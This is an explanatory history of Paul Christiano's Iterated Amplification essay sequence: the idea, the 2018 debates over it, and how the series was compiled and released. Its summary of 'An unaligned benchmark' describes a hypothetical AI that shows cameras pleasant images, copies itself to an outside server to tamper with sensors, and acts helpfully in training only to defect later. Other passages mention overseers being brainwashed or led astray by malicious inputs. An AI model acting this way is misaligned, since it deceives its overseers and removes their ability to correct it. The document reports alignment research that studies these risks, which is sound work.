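# How Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification sequence was compiled and structured

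## Christiano's essays and the idea they describe, 2014 to mid-2018

*Iterated Amplification* is a series of essays by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how people might train an AI more capable than themselves and still have it try to do what they want. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for researchers in the field, published the series between November 2018 and February 2019 as a "sequence", an ordered set of posts with its own contents page. It has a preface and 22 posts in five parts. Christiano had already published most of the material online in essays dating back to 2014.

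In 2018 Christiano worked at OpenAI. According to Daniel Filan's introduction to him on the podcast AXRP, he had finished a PhD in learning theory (the mathematics of what a program can learn from data) in 2017 and then joined OpenAI to research alignment. Most of his writing on the subject was on his blog, ai-alignment.com. The essays link to one another heavily and have no set reading order. When Alex Zhu, a reader who had discussed the ideas with Christiano many times, wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), he had to refer people to about twenty of the essays by title. The name of the central idea also varied. Christiano's titles included "ALBA" and "Capability amplification", while a guest post on the blog by Ajeya Cotra was called "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Christiano later recommended the sequence to readers who wanted something more structured than the blog.

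### The loop

Much of machine learning involves rating what a system does and training it to get higher ratings. In a board game, the rules determine the rating. A person has to rate a legal strategy or a plan for a power grid, and can no longer judge the system's work well once it goes beyond what they can check. Christiano proposes making the judge more capable at the same pace as the system.

Iterated amplification starts with a human and a weak assistant, which the human can train unaided because the human is still smarter. The process then alternates between two steps.

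1. **Amplification.** The human takes on a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into parts, hands the parts to many copies of the current assistant and puts the answers together. The human and the copies form a team, slow and expensive to run but more capable than any of its members.
2. **Distillation.** The team trains a new assistant to do quickly what the team does slowly. The new assistant can learn by copying the team, by earning the team's approval, or both.

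The new assistant replaces the old one, the human gets many copies of it, and the process repeats, with the human taking part in every round. In symbols, if H is the human and A₀ the first assistant, each later assistant is Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

The scheme relies on the team being able to judge an assistant that is stronger than the last one. Zhu described each round as two steps forward and one step back. Amplification greatly increases ability and distillation loses some of it, so the new assistant is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the team that trains it. The team also asks the assistant to justify its answers in as much detail as the team likes. A full examination takes a lot of effort, so the team does it rarely and at random, and penalises any sign of subversion heavily, much as a tax authority does with audits. Zhu acknowledged that nothing guarantees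 that the assistant's explanations match its actual reasoning, but the hope is that honest answers are the easiest way to pass.

Introducing the series in November 2018, Christiano put the case for the scheme as a few key hopes:

- An overseer who is smarter than the agent in training can safely provide the training objective.
- Training can work with very sparse feedback, so the overseer may be very expensive to run.
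- A team of aligned agents may be smarter than any one of them and still be aligned.

"Aligned" here means only that the agent is trying to do what its operator wants. If all the hopes hold, the argument works like a proof by induction. It starts with the human, who is aligned with themselves, and at each later stage a team of the best agents so far can oversee the training of a slightly better one. The argument depends most on the third hope, which critics challenged first.

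### An illustration with numbers

In an invented example, a person has one hour for each question and can consult ten copies of an assistant, which at first does in a moment what the person could do in an hour. The first team therefore puts in 11 hours' worth of thinking, one from the person and ten from the copies. If distillation loses nothing, the next assistant can do 11 hours' worth in a moment, and the second team puts in 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours. The third puts in 1 + 10 × 111 = 1,111 hours, or about 28 forty-hour weeks, while the person still spends one hour.

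Distillation will lose something, of course. The last two columns assume that each new assistant keeps only half of what its team could do.

| Round | Team's hours, nothing lost | Team's hours, half lost each round | New assistant's hours, half lost each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 111 | 56 | 28 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 281 | 140.5 |

Growth slows from about tenfold a round to about fivefold. With ten copies, the total levels off only if an assistant keeps less than a tenth of its team's work. The second row also shows the two steps forward and one back. The steps forward go from an assistant worth 5.5 hours to a team worth 56, and the step back is to the new assistant that team judges, which is worth 28.

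No person in this arrangement thinks for longer than an hour, and it is an open question whether 1,111 hours of thought in one-hour pieces can match what one person would do in 28 weeks. Christiano calls the idealised version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end.

### Four months of objections and explanations

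LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this argument took place, has a topic page called *Iterated Amplification* (2020). It lists nine posts published between 5 March and 1 July 2018, only one of them by Christiano. The earliest is a link to Cotra's guest post, which explains the scheme. In most of the others, other people try to work out what Christiano meant or to show that the scheme would fail.

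Christiano himself invited criticism in *Prize for probable problems*, posted on 8 March 2018, which offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was "doomed", with entries due by 20 April. He listed ways it might fail. Some kinds of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to split up safely. Amplification might magnify certain errors. Even if amplification worked well, an overseer might fail to see what its trainee was doing. He also warned that the contest wasn't fair, because the ideas "have not been articulated clearly", so even a badly mistaken one might be hard to refute.

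Wei Dai won the largest award, $5,000, for a post and the surrounding discussion on "corrigibility", roughly an AI's disposition to stay helpful and leave people in control. Dai worried that an AI might not be able to learn this in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security. One version of the scheme shows each worker only a sliver of the input, so that no single worker sees enough to be led astray. Langlois pointed out that a network of such workers can probably still carry out any computation, so a malicious input could act as a program that runs on the whole network. William Saunders added that workers who see less may also be worse at spotting such an input. Saunders won $2,000 for a post that, Christiano said, clearly explained a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano said the entries had sharpened his thinking and shown him where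 he needed to communicate more clearly.

The LessWrong writer Vaniver posted "My confusions with Paul's Agenda" on 20 April, the day the contest closed. The post dealt mostly with approval-directed agents, AIs that pick whichever action their overseer would rate highest. A year later, in *The View from 2018*, Vaniver (2019) still thought the objections were sound, but only against "the thing I was hallucinating Paul meant". Vaniver had misunderstood how the argument for alignment was supposed to work. One careful reader's mistake proves little about the essays, but it is consistent with what Christiano himself had said about them in March.

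The most searching criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favoured a more mathematical route to safe AI. Yudkowsky wrote *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) on 16 March and published it on 19 May with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. His main objection is that combining good agents doesn't ensure that the resulting system is good. If a crowd of decent people were trained to operate the pieces of a computer, each following local rules, their decency would have no effect on what the computer did, because an agent's good intentions can only govern what it understands, and none of these people could see what the computer was doing.

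Yudkowsky illustrated this with a test case. He imagined agents that each run for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. He doubted they could ever do it using only what they understand. If they did it by operating a larger intelligence they didn't understand, he argued, that intelligence could have any goals, and the agents' alignment wouldn't carry over to it.

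Christiano agreed that aligned agents can jointly carry out unaligned optimization, and that the scheme would then be back where it started. But he argued that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" and comes from particular optimization pressures inside a system. His plan was therefore to start with weak agents that contain no such pressure, combine them in ways that add ability without adding that pressure, and iterate. He described the question of whether such combinations exist for the tasks people care about as a disagreement about how far thinking can be split up, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

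This reply is coherent, but it leaves open whether anything powerful can meet its condition for safe amplification. A long exchange in the comments narrowed the question somewhat. One commenter doubted that small pieces of work could ever replace a year of first-rate scientific reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do the same, because a week is long enough to absorb what others have found and build on it, while half an hour is not. On that view, the size of each piece matters more than the number of pieces, and the hour given to the person in the illustration above may be too short. The first experiments didn't settle the question either. In October 2018 OpenAI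 reported that iterated amplification had performed about as well as ordinary supervised training without seeing the correct answers, but it called the work preliminary and had yet to use feedback from actual humans.

Yudkowsky's second criticism concerned distillation. Imitation attracted him to the scheme, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person is exactly as trustworthy as that person. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee. Developers can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it doesn't also send out phone signals. Perfect imitation is also harder than superior performance. It is easier to build a Go program that beats a past master than one whose play scholars can't tell from his. An AI able to copy people perfectly would already be dangerously capable, and if the copy were imperfect, the guarantee could quickly disappear.

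Here Christiano agreed with nearly all of it and said he wasn't relying on perfect imitation. He meant to use a smarter overseer that could partly see how the trainee worked, and methods for preventing rare but disastrous failures. Both problems were unsolved, and he wrote that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He also accepted that even a tenfold slowdown relative to unsafe AI would almost certainly make the plan fail. Yudkowsky remained unpersuaded that the scheme worked in its current state, but he recommended that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use.

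Second-hand summaries caused further misunderstanding. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, condensed the debate into four objections and replies. The first reply was "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A commenter thought Christiano was claiming to have already removed this pressure and accused him of self-delusion. Christiano explained that he had been stating a goal.

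Zhu wrote the FAQ, posted on 1 July, to clear up this sort of confusion. It went through several drafts, and Christiano had serious errors corrected before endorsing the last as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu explained that the AI would learn what its overseer approves of in the short term, not a full theory of human values. Even a vague grasp of people is enough to know that they disapprove of being killed or manipulated. Zhu also said it was a common misconception that the scheme was just repeated copying. Copying gets each new assistant started, but most of the assurance of alignment comes from the training and questioning that follow. Instructions passed down through a hundred layers of delegation would normally arrive garbled, so each generation has to hand on corrigibility, which Zhu described as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned. Christiano was betting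 that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more so. He had no proof of this, and Zhu reported that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if it turned out to be false.

The FAQ argues against Yudkowsky's main point with a calculation. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that every drop of 20 points makes the work take a hundred times longer. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years, which is absurdly long but finite, and a large enough tree of helpers could in principle supply that time. The conclusion follows if the same ratio holds at lower IQs. Yudkowsky would have rejected the ratio, because he wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, living one day each, would ever invent the wheel.

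Zhu listed four open problems: guaranteeing against worst-case failure, understanding what goes on inside a trained system, defining corrigibility formally, and amplifying without introducing misalignment. He wrote that the agenda was "not very close" to complete, and that people kept mistaking Christiano's optimism about it for a belief that he had solved alignment. Zhu was also still confused about how HCH relates to the agents that the process actually trains. One reader, who had known only "individual bits and pieces" of the agenda, later said the FAQ was what first helped them understand it as a whole, and eventually went to work on it. Zhu had not meant the FAQ as an introduction; he recommended Cotra's summary for that, and the blog for Christiano's own writing.

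## How the sequence was compiled, edited and released

On 10 July 2018, nine days after Zhu posted the FAQ, the team behind LessWrong announced a test version of a new site for alignment researchers. The site officially launched as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October. Both dates come from the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock built the AI Alignment Forum. It replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which belonged to Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the team imported the old forum's posts.

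The builders of the AI Alignment Forum wanted one place where researchers from different organisations could talk. In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, Habryka, Pace and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. These people published on OpenAI's and DeepMind's blogs, on the older forum, on LessWrong and, in Christiano's case, on ai-alignment.com. The builders thought none of these sites suited a discussion among all of them, and that where discussion did happen, writers couldn't tell how much they could expect readers to know already.

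Only members could post on the new Forum, and the team expected to add members slowly. Everyone else could post and comment on LessWrong, where Forum posts also appeared automatically. Members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum. The team recommended that newcomers start by commenting on the Forum's posts, which is hard to do without background. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, posted on launch day, Habryka described two ways to help new people get started, better introductory material and easier access to the discussion. The team had worked with researchers on three new sequences, which it hoped would be "a major part of how new people get involved".

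Established researchers wanted material like the sequence less than they wanted new work. The team had asked people invited to the test version how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw), and 34 replied. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and clearer explanations of earlier research 3.7, or somewhat less than one post every week or two. The launch plan was for about one sequence post a day.

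### Who compiled what

Habryka and colleagues named the people responsible for each sequence. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, about AI systems that are part of the world they act in. Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, about whether an AI could infer from people's behavior what they want. Habryka and colleagues described the third sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, as "written and compiled by Paul Christiano of OpenAI".

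The final contents page of *Iterated Amplification* also lists Christiano as curator. Describing the sequence as written by him is slightly inaccurate, because two of the 22 posts that follow the preface are by other people. Ajeya Cotra wrote "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", the guest post from Christiano's blog, and Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote "Factored Cognition".

Shah's role in the launch extended beyond one sequence, but there is no evidence that Shah edited Christiano's. In *Alignment Newsletter #31*, Shah (2018) told subscribers on 5 November about "collating the value learning sequence". The first half of *Value Learning* was mostly existing blog posts that Shah had selected and tied together, one of them by Christiano. Shah also planned to summarise all three sequences in the newsletter, giving each its own category of weekly summaries. The sequences were meant to teach key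 ideas, so Shah would otherwise probably have highlighted every post. Issue 31 has categories only for *Embedded Agency* and *Value Learning* because Christiano's series had not yet begun. Issue 35, of 4 December, links to Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), which the Forum had republished a week earlier.

Shah's comments on the series read like an outsider's. Under the first post, Christiano's *The Steering Problem* (2018), Shah worried about "not properly understanding the motivations" behind it and asked why it lacked an argument that seemed necessary, a question an editor would probably have asked before publication.

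### From the blog to the Forum

Two versions of the contents page survive. The earlier one describes *Iterated Amplification* as "upcoming" and lists 24 essays in five parts, with an appendix. The titles of the parts, the short introductions to them and the order of the essays are the same in the final version, so Christiano had settled the structure before the release began. The differences are at the two ends:

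- The fifth part originally had seven essays. The last two, "Universality and security amplification" and "Approval-maximizing representations", are missing from the final page.
- Zhu's FAQ was to be the appendix, under four headings: the goal of the research, how it builds aligned systems, whether such systems would still be useful, and the state of the work. The final page has no appendix.
- The final page adds a preface by Christiano.

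Neither page gives a reason for the cuts. The dropped FAQ had been the only piece in the series by a reader who had struggled with the ideas and then tried to explain them to others. The preface gives readers some of the same orientation, but it is much shorter and doesn't answer objections.

Christiano arranged the essays by subject, so the first part does not follow the order in which he wrote them. It begins with a document from 2014, continues with two essays from spring 2018 and ends with one from 2016. The four essays in the second part are in the order he wrote them, from December 2014 to June 2017.

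The texts changed little, at least in these first two parts. The largest known cut is in *The Steering Problem*. A note at the end describes it as an abridgement of the 2014 document, most of which later posts in the series had superseded. The abridged text still refers readers to a discussion in "section 3", which is no longer there. Similarly, in *Prosaic AI alignment* Christiano mentions a situation he described in "my last post", meaning a blog post about destructive technologies, but the previous post in the series is *An unaligned benchmark*, which covers a different subject. *Corrigibility* still opens with the warning "rambling" and still describes something as very easy to implement "in 2017".

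Christiano wrote "Approval-directed agents" in 2014. He later added a note to one section withdrawing that section's conclusions, and said he hoped to publish newer work clearly "by the end of 2016". The Forum published the essay in November 2018 with the note intact, although it was by then about two years out of date.

The vocabulary wasn't standardised either. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano wrote that several of his earlier arguments should have relied on corrigibility instead of "benignity", his word for an agent acting in line with people's preferences. The next part of the sequence still includes an essay called "Benign model-free RL". A post from March 2026, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, recommends the series as "a curated overview as of 2018". That describes the selection fairly, but readers who want to know what Christiano thought in 2018 have to check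 each essay's date.

### The release

The posts on the Forum end with unsigned notes, usually with the date of first publication and the title and date of the next post. Either Christiano or the Forum's staff could have written them. In the table, "planned" marks a date taken from the note under the preceding post. Most of the other Forum dates come from LessWrong's topic page *Iterated Amplification*. They are in Universal Time, so some posts may have appeared on the previous evening in California.

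| Part | Post | Author | First published, where known | On the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification | Christiano | New for the series | 10 Nov 2018 |
| 1. Problem statement | The Steering Problem | Christiano | 2014, in a longer version | 13 Nov 2018 |
| 1 | Clarifying "AI Alignment" | Christiano | 7 Apr 2018 | 15 Nov 2018 (planned) |
| 1 | An unaligned benchmark | Christiano | 11 Mar 2018 | 17 Nov 2018 (planned) |
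| 1 | Prosaic AI alignment | Christiano | 19 Nov 2016 | 20 Nov 2018 (planned) |
| 2. Basic intuition | Approval-directed agents | Christiano | 1 Dec 2014 | 22 Nov 2018 |
| 2 | Approval-directed bootstrapping | Christiano | 21 Dec 2014 | 25 Nov 2018 |
| 2 | Humans Consulting HCH | Christiano | 29 Jan 2016 | 25 Nov 2018 |
| 2 | Corrigibility | Christiano | 10 June 2017 | 27 Nov 2018 |
| 3. The scheme | Iterated Distillation and Amplification | Cotra | By 5 Mar 2018 | 30 Nov 2018 |
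| 3 | Benign model-free RL | Christiano | – | 2 Dec 2018 |
| 3 | Factored Cognition | Stuhlmüller | – | 5 Dec 2018 |
| 3 | Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts (link to a paper) | Christiano (posted by) | – | 6 Jan 2019 |
| 3 | AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification | Christiano | – | 9 Jan 2019 |
| 4. What needs doing | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment | Christiano | – | 13 Jan 2019 |
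| 4 | The reward engineering problem | Christiano | – | 16 Jan 2019 |
| 4 | Capability amplification | Christiano | – | 20 Jan 2019 |
| 4 | Learning with catastrophes | Christiano | – | 20–24 Jan 2019, judging by its place in the order |
| 5. Possible approaches | Thoughts on reward engineering | Christiano | – | 24 Jan 2019 |
| 5 | Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance | Christiano | – | 28 Jan 2019 |
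| 5 | Reliability amplification | Christiano | – | 31 Jan 2019 |
| 5 | Security amplification | Christiano | – | 6 Feb 2019 |
| 5 | Meta-execution | Christiano | – | Dated 1 Nov 2018; planned for 8 Feb 2019 |

According to the earlier contents page, a post would appear every two to three days on average. The Forum kept to this plan until 5 December, publishing twelve entries in 25 days. It published other sequences on the days between. The text of *Embedded Agency* was due the day after *The Steering Problem*. Later in November, Christiano's essays alternated with mathematical exercises by Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on fixed points (values that a function leaves unchanged), which weren't part of the original three sequences. No sequence post was scheduled for 26 November, only issue 34 of Shah's newsletter.

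Then the series stopped for 32 days, three posts into the third part, which the contents page calls the core of the sequence. The break spans Christmas and New Year, which may be enough to explain it. From 6 January the pace was slower, with ten posts in 31 days, or about one every three and a half days. At the promised rate the series would have finished between 24 December and 15 January, but it ran into February.

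"Security amplification" was due on Saturday 2 February but came out on the 6th. A note under it scheduled "Meta-execution" for Friday 8 February, but the Forum's date for that post is 1 November 2018, nine days before the preface. The February date fits better with the post's place at the end of the series. The site may have kept the date of an early draft, though that is a guess.

A reader also commented under the preface that the contents page omitted these last two posts, even though the scheduling notes placed them in the sequence. Both are on the final version of the page, so someone must have added them later. Until then, the list would have ended at "Reliability amplification".

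### How Christiano meant people to read it

In the preface, Christiano wrote that the sequence was meant to convey the intuitions behind iterated amplification, define it and present some of the important open questions. He was writing for readers who wanted a fairly detailed understanding, enough to follow most public discussion of the idea. He also hoped the series would inform alignment research by people who never thought about amplification again. He wrote that it would be easier for readers who knew some machine learning, statistics and online learning (the study of programs that learn from data arriving one piece at a time), and who had read other work on alignment, but that others could reasonably start anyway and skip whatever depended on that background.

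The essays still link to each other and to outside posts, as they did on the blog, but Christiano designed the series to make sense when read in order without following the links. After the first part, each post was meant to stand on its own and take up a basic question that earlier posts had raised. For example, "Approval-directed bootstrapping" follows the essay on approval-directed agents and starts by asking where to find an overseer smart enough to direct them.

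Christiano warned readers not to expect a "big reveal". He said that anyone bored by the first part could skip it, but anyone bored by the later parts should probably give up, since the series was unlikely to improve. He suggested that some readers might prefer to start with the third part, going back when they got lost and reading the first two parts afterwards. Those who already understood the scheme could browse the fourth and fifth parts for details they hadn't considered. Another copy of the contents page for *Iterated Amplification* numbers the parts from 0 to 4, so the third part is number 2 there.

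According to the contents page, the first four posts of the third part describe variants of the same idea from different perspectives, and readers can concentrate on whichever they find clearest and skim the rest. A reader who follows this advice literally has a very short route into the series, reading one post closely, skimming three, and consulting the earlier parts as needed.

The option of starting in the middle was useful because the opening doesn't work for everyone. Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user who had read much of the series twice, told Ben Pace in the comments under *The Steering Problem* that the structure of the first part was confusing. The post is about how to make good use of an AI that already has human-level abilities, while the rest of the series is about how to train one from scratch, and Harth couldn't see how the two connected. Pace had found the same post a great help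 because it tied the technical work to a real-world problem, and Pace felt able for the first time to understand what motivated Christiano's research. Other posts explained a detail clearly without making it obvious why the detail mattered.

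## The first two parts, on the problem and the intuitions

In *The Steering Problem*, the post that confused Harth and helped Pace, Christiano asks whether people could use "black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities" to write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities". A black box is a component that programmers can use without knowing how it works.

He makes the question concrete with an imagined human called Hugh. The programmers have boxes that match Hugh at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as judging how likely a statement is, learning from labelled examples or earning rewards in some environment. They must use these boxes to build a program as useful as Hugh. Anyone who could get a job done by consulting Hugh must be able to switch to the program without using much more time, computation or labor, and without serious new side effects. A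 commenter asked why it wasn't enough for the program to be capable of the job. Christiano replied that a way to use the program doesn't help a person who can't find it.

His example of the difficulty is an AI that runs an academic conference. Its owners could try to write down everything that makes a conference good, but that might take forever. They could have it copy successful organisers, but then it would never outperform them. Or they could tell it to maximise their satisfaction, but then it would design the conference to score well on the feedback form. A computer that could run any algorithm in a single step would not obviously help, because the owners still couldn't say what they wanted it to compute.

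Harth couldn't connect this with training a system from scratch, and also found the motivation trivial. In Harth's view, most training methods plainly reward the wrong thing, so one that might not is worth investigating. Pace answered that many people had been confused for years about why Christiano did this research, and that the other posts, including the next one, don't explain why the problem matters.

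Harth was right that the post poses a somewhat different problem from the one iterated amplification is trying to solve, which the contents page says the first part will clarify. Christiano's note that later posts supersede most of the 2014 document also supports Harth, since it means the post is left over from an older project. But Christiano kept the portion that Pace valued, which explains why "be useful" is so hard to specify. The post is also more relevant to the second part than Harth allowed, because that part brings back Hugh and again treats an AI's abilities as black boxes. The post works as motivation, and readers can find the problem statement in the next post.

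### What "aligned" means

"Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" keeps the "well-motivated" half of the steering problem and drops the "useful" half. It defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. An aligned AI can misread instructions, overlook side effects or even build an unaligned AI by accident. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

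Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for a machine to "try", and a machine may not end up with the goal its trainers reward. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people make that their aim. In an interview on AXRP (2021), he gave the same definition the more specific name "intent alignment".

Shah, commenting on the post, treated the definition as a new way to divide up the work. Researchers usually divided it into defining the behavior they wanted and then building a system to optimize for it. Shah saw Christiano as dividing it into motivation (getting the AI to try to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). Under the usual division, a small error in specifying the behavior can be disastrous because a powerful optimizer will exploit it. A well-meaning but clumsy AI would probably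 make smaller mistakes. Humans also show that the right motivation is possible, since one person can sincerely try to help another even though nobody can write down what perfect help would be. Shah admitted that the new division was informal and that little research had used it.

Wei Dai thought it was a good explanation but objected that it made two problems look less important by treating them as matters of competence. Dai thought both were crucial: helping people work out what they value, and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might still give people power faster than their moral judgment could develop, invent entertainments they couldn't resist, or persuade them with a compelling but wrong moral argument. Dai considered this kind of corruption about as great a danger as badly motivated AI. Dai also objected to Christiano's use of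 the word "alignment", because Dai believed MIRI had used it first for the broader set of problems, and because adopting Christiano's usage seemed to imply accepting his priorities.

Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to quietly settle which research comes first, and said he shouldn't have described the excluded problems in the post as "much less urgent". But he still estimated that work on value corruption would have about a tenth of the impact, and thought that ten people working on motivation for each person working on corruption was roughly right. In another comment he promised to soften the wording, then added that on reflection it basically said what he meant, and the sentence is still in the post.

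Christiano and Dai disagreed partly about words. Christiano used what a person "wants" to mean something idealised, while Dai had taken him to mean the person's present understanding of their wishes. Dai was even willing to call the broad problem "beneficial AI" and keep "alignment" for the narrow one, if everybody could agree to switch. They still disagreed about the size of a risk, and no definition could resolve that. Dai's worry about the word still seems fair to methodical readers of the series, who could easily take "aligned" to guarantee that things will turn out well.

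Christiano also wrote in this thread that he should have updated the post before it ran again in the sequence. A discussion that April had produced a compromise definition, which also covered ways of coping with an AI that is trying to do the wrong thing, but the Forum republished the narrower version seven months later.

### An AI to compete with

In "An unaligned benchmark", Christiano describes an AI system that might work very well but would probably not be aligned. Its design borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. One component learns to predict what the AI will observe after each action. Another learns to predict how people would score sequences of actions and predicted observations. The system then searches for long sequences that would score highly. Christiano thought that with powerful enough networks, the system could plausibly outcompete humans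 decisively.

The problem is that the AI aims for observations that look good to people. As its plans grow too complicated to follow, people can judge them only by their predicted results, and showing a camera pleasant pictures is often easier than improving the world. Asking the scorers to check that humans remain in control doesn't solve this, because they can tell at most whether humans appear to be. For instance, the AI might set up a copy of itself on an outside server and have the copy tamper with the sensors.

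Better scores wouldn't be enough either, because many different networks could perform well on the training examples, and some would have the wrong goals. One of those might behave helpfully in training only because that served its goals, and then stop when circumstances changed.

Christiano calls the unaligned system a benchmark because a safe AI has to compete with it. The further safe systems fall short, the more pressure everyone is under to give up on them and take their chances. So the third post requires the aligned AI to be nearly as capable as the unaligned one, which the definition of alignment doesn't. He thought his own research might meet this requirement if amplification could be made good enough and other techniques could eliminate "bad" behavior. His leading candidate for what should count as bad was a lack of corrigibility, the subject of the last essay in the second part.

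The fourth post, "Prosaic AI alignment", justifies planning around machine learning of this familiar kind. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that people would build "prosaic" artificial general intelligence by scaling up existing techniques, without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Researchers who assume this can test their proposals on existing systems. "Prosaic" describes the methods and implies no limit on ability, and Christiano wanted his approach to work for machines much smarter than people. The first post includes his 2014 forecast that machines probably wouldn't match human abilities "in the next few decades". That forecast is compatible with planning for prosaic AI, since one can plan for something without expecting it, but the series doesn't explain the change of emphasis.

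### Approval instead of goals

Christiano writes on the contents page of *Iterated Amplification* that the intuitions in the second part "may be more important than the scheme itself", though considerably more informal. He doesn't say why. Amplification is one way to produce an overseer who can keep up with an AI, whereas these essays are about what kind of AI is worth overseeing, so the likeliest reason is that their conclusions could still be right if amplification failed. The March 2026 post for "IDA skeptics" addresses readers who take roughly this view.

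"Approval-directed agents" introduces Arthur, an AI that works for Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves most likely to win, but Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think best, so he can't use a brilliant move that Hugh would fail to appreciate.

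In return for that limit, Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm. A goal-directed AI that is given slightly the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. Arthur has no such reason, so if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does a half-hearted job and someone notices. Hugh can also approve of changes to Arthur's reasoning, or to who oversees him, so the designers don't have to get everything right at the start. Hugh only has to judge the next action, while anyone choosing a goal for a very powerful AI may in principle have to evaluate the whole future.

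Arthur's behaviour depends on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by penalising excess caution only slightly. For example, he could give a detour 0.995 if the bridge would have held and 1 if it would have collapsed. The detour's expected rating is then 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

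A more serious problem is that Arthur might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. One commenter imagined Arthur testing every possible action on a simulated Hugh until a description brainwashed Hugh into approving. Christiano's partial answer is to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur would then perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and wouldn't look for errors to exploit. But someone replying to the commenter conceded that even a stupid search will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it runs long enough, so Hugh needs to be smarter than whatever proposes the actions.

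"Approval-directed bootstrapping" gives a short answer to that need and describes an early form of the loop in iterated amplification. According to the copy on Arbital, a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly smarter than itself, and so on up to the limit of the available technology. In practice, Hugh can consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions.

### A human consulting copies of himself

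In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano extends the idea that Hugh's advisers can have advisers of their own. He defines HCH by imagining that Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Yudkowsky suggested making the name a recursive acronym. Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be, despite "plenty of problems".

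Nobody can build this machine, so Christiano also defines versions people could build. One uses a program, P, that predicts what a human would say after consulting P's own earlier predictions. Another trains an AI to give answers that a human, with help from that AI, will rate highly. Neither can be more capable than the program it is built on. Christiano guessed that the version trained on ratings could probably match that program's full ability and that the predictive one probably couldn't. He was also unsure whether either would keep reflecting the human's judgment. A more cautious human is safer to rely on but gets less out of the system.

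Richard Kennaway, a LessWrong commenter, asked how the recursion could end, since a Hugh who passes his question to the machine is only passing it to another Hugh who will do the same. Vaniver replied that some strategies do fail in this way, but that Hugh can break a question into smaller ones. For example, he might see that three smaller results would be enough to prove a mathematical conjecture, and ask for each separately. His copies split those further until they reach pieces they can prove unaided, then pass the proofs back up. Any copy can also report that he made no progress.

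Another commenter, cousin_it, noticed that more than one machine might satisfy the definition, including one that gives every Hugh a "universal answer" that brainwashes him into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if the chain of questions can go on forever, and that ruling out the bad cases would take real work.

cousin_it then asked what a limited version could achieve, with ten levels of people who each have one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass along references to material without reading it all. That tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 and so on up to a billion people, or about three million years of work in one-day pieces. cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't long enough to get fluent in calculus and asked what a typical person in the tree would actually be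 doing. The thread has no answer to that, and it is nearly the same question that Yudkowsky had asked in the spring about agents who live for a day.

### Corrigibility

The tree is only useful if it keeps acting in Hugh's interests, however capable it is. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that this is easier to achieve than people think. He uses "corrigible" in the broadest possible sense, to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions and keep control of their resources.

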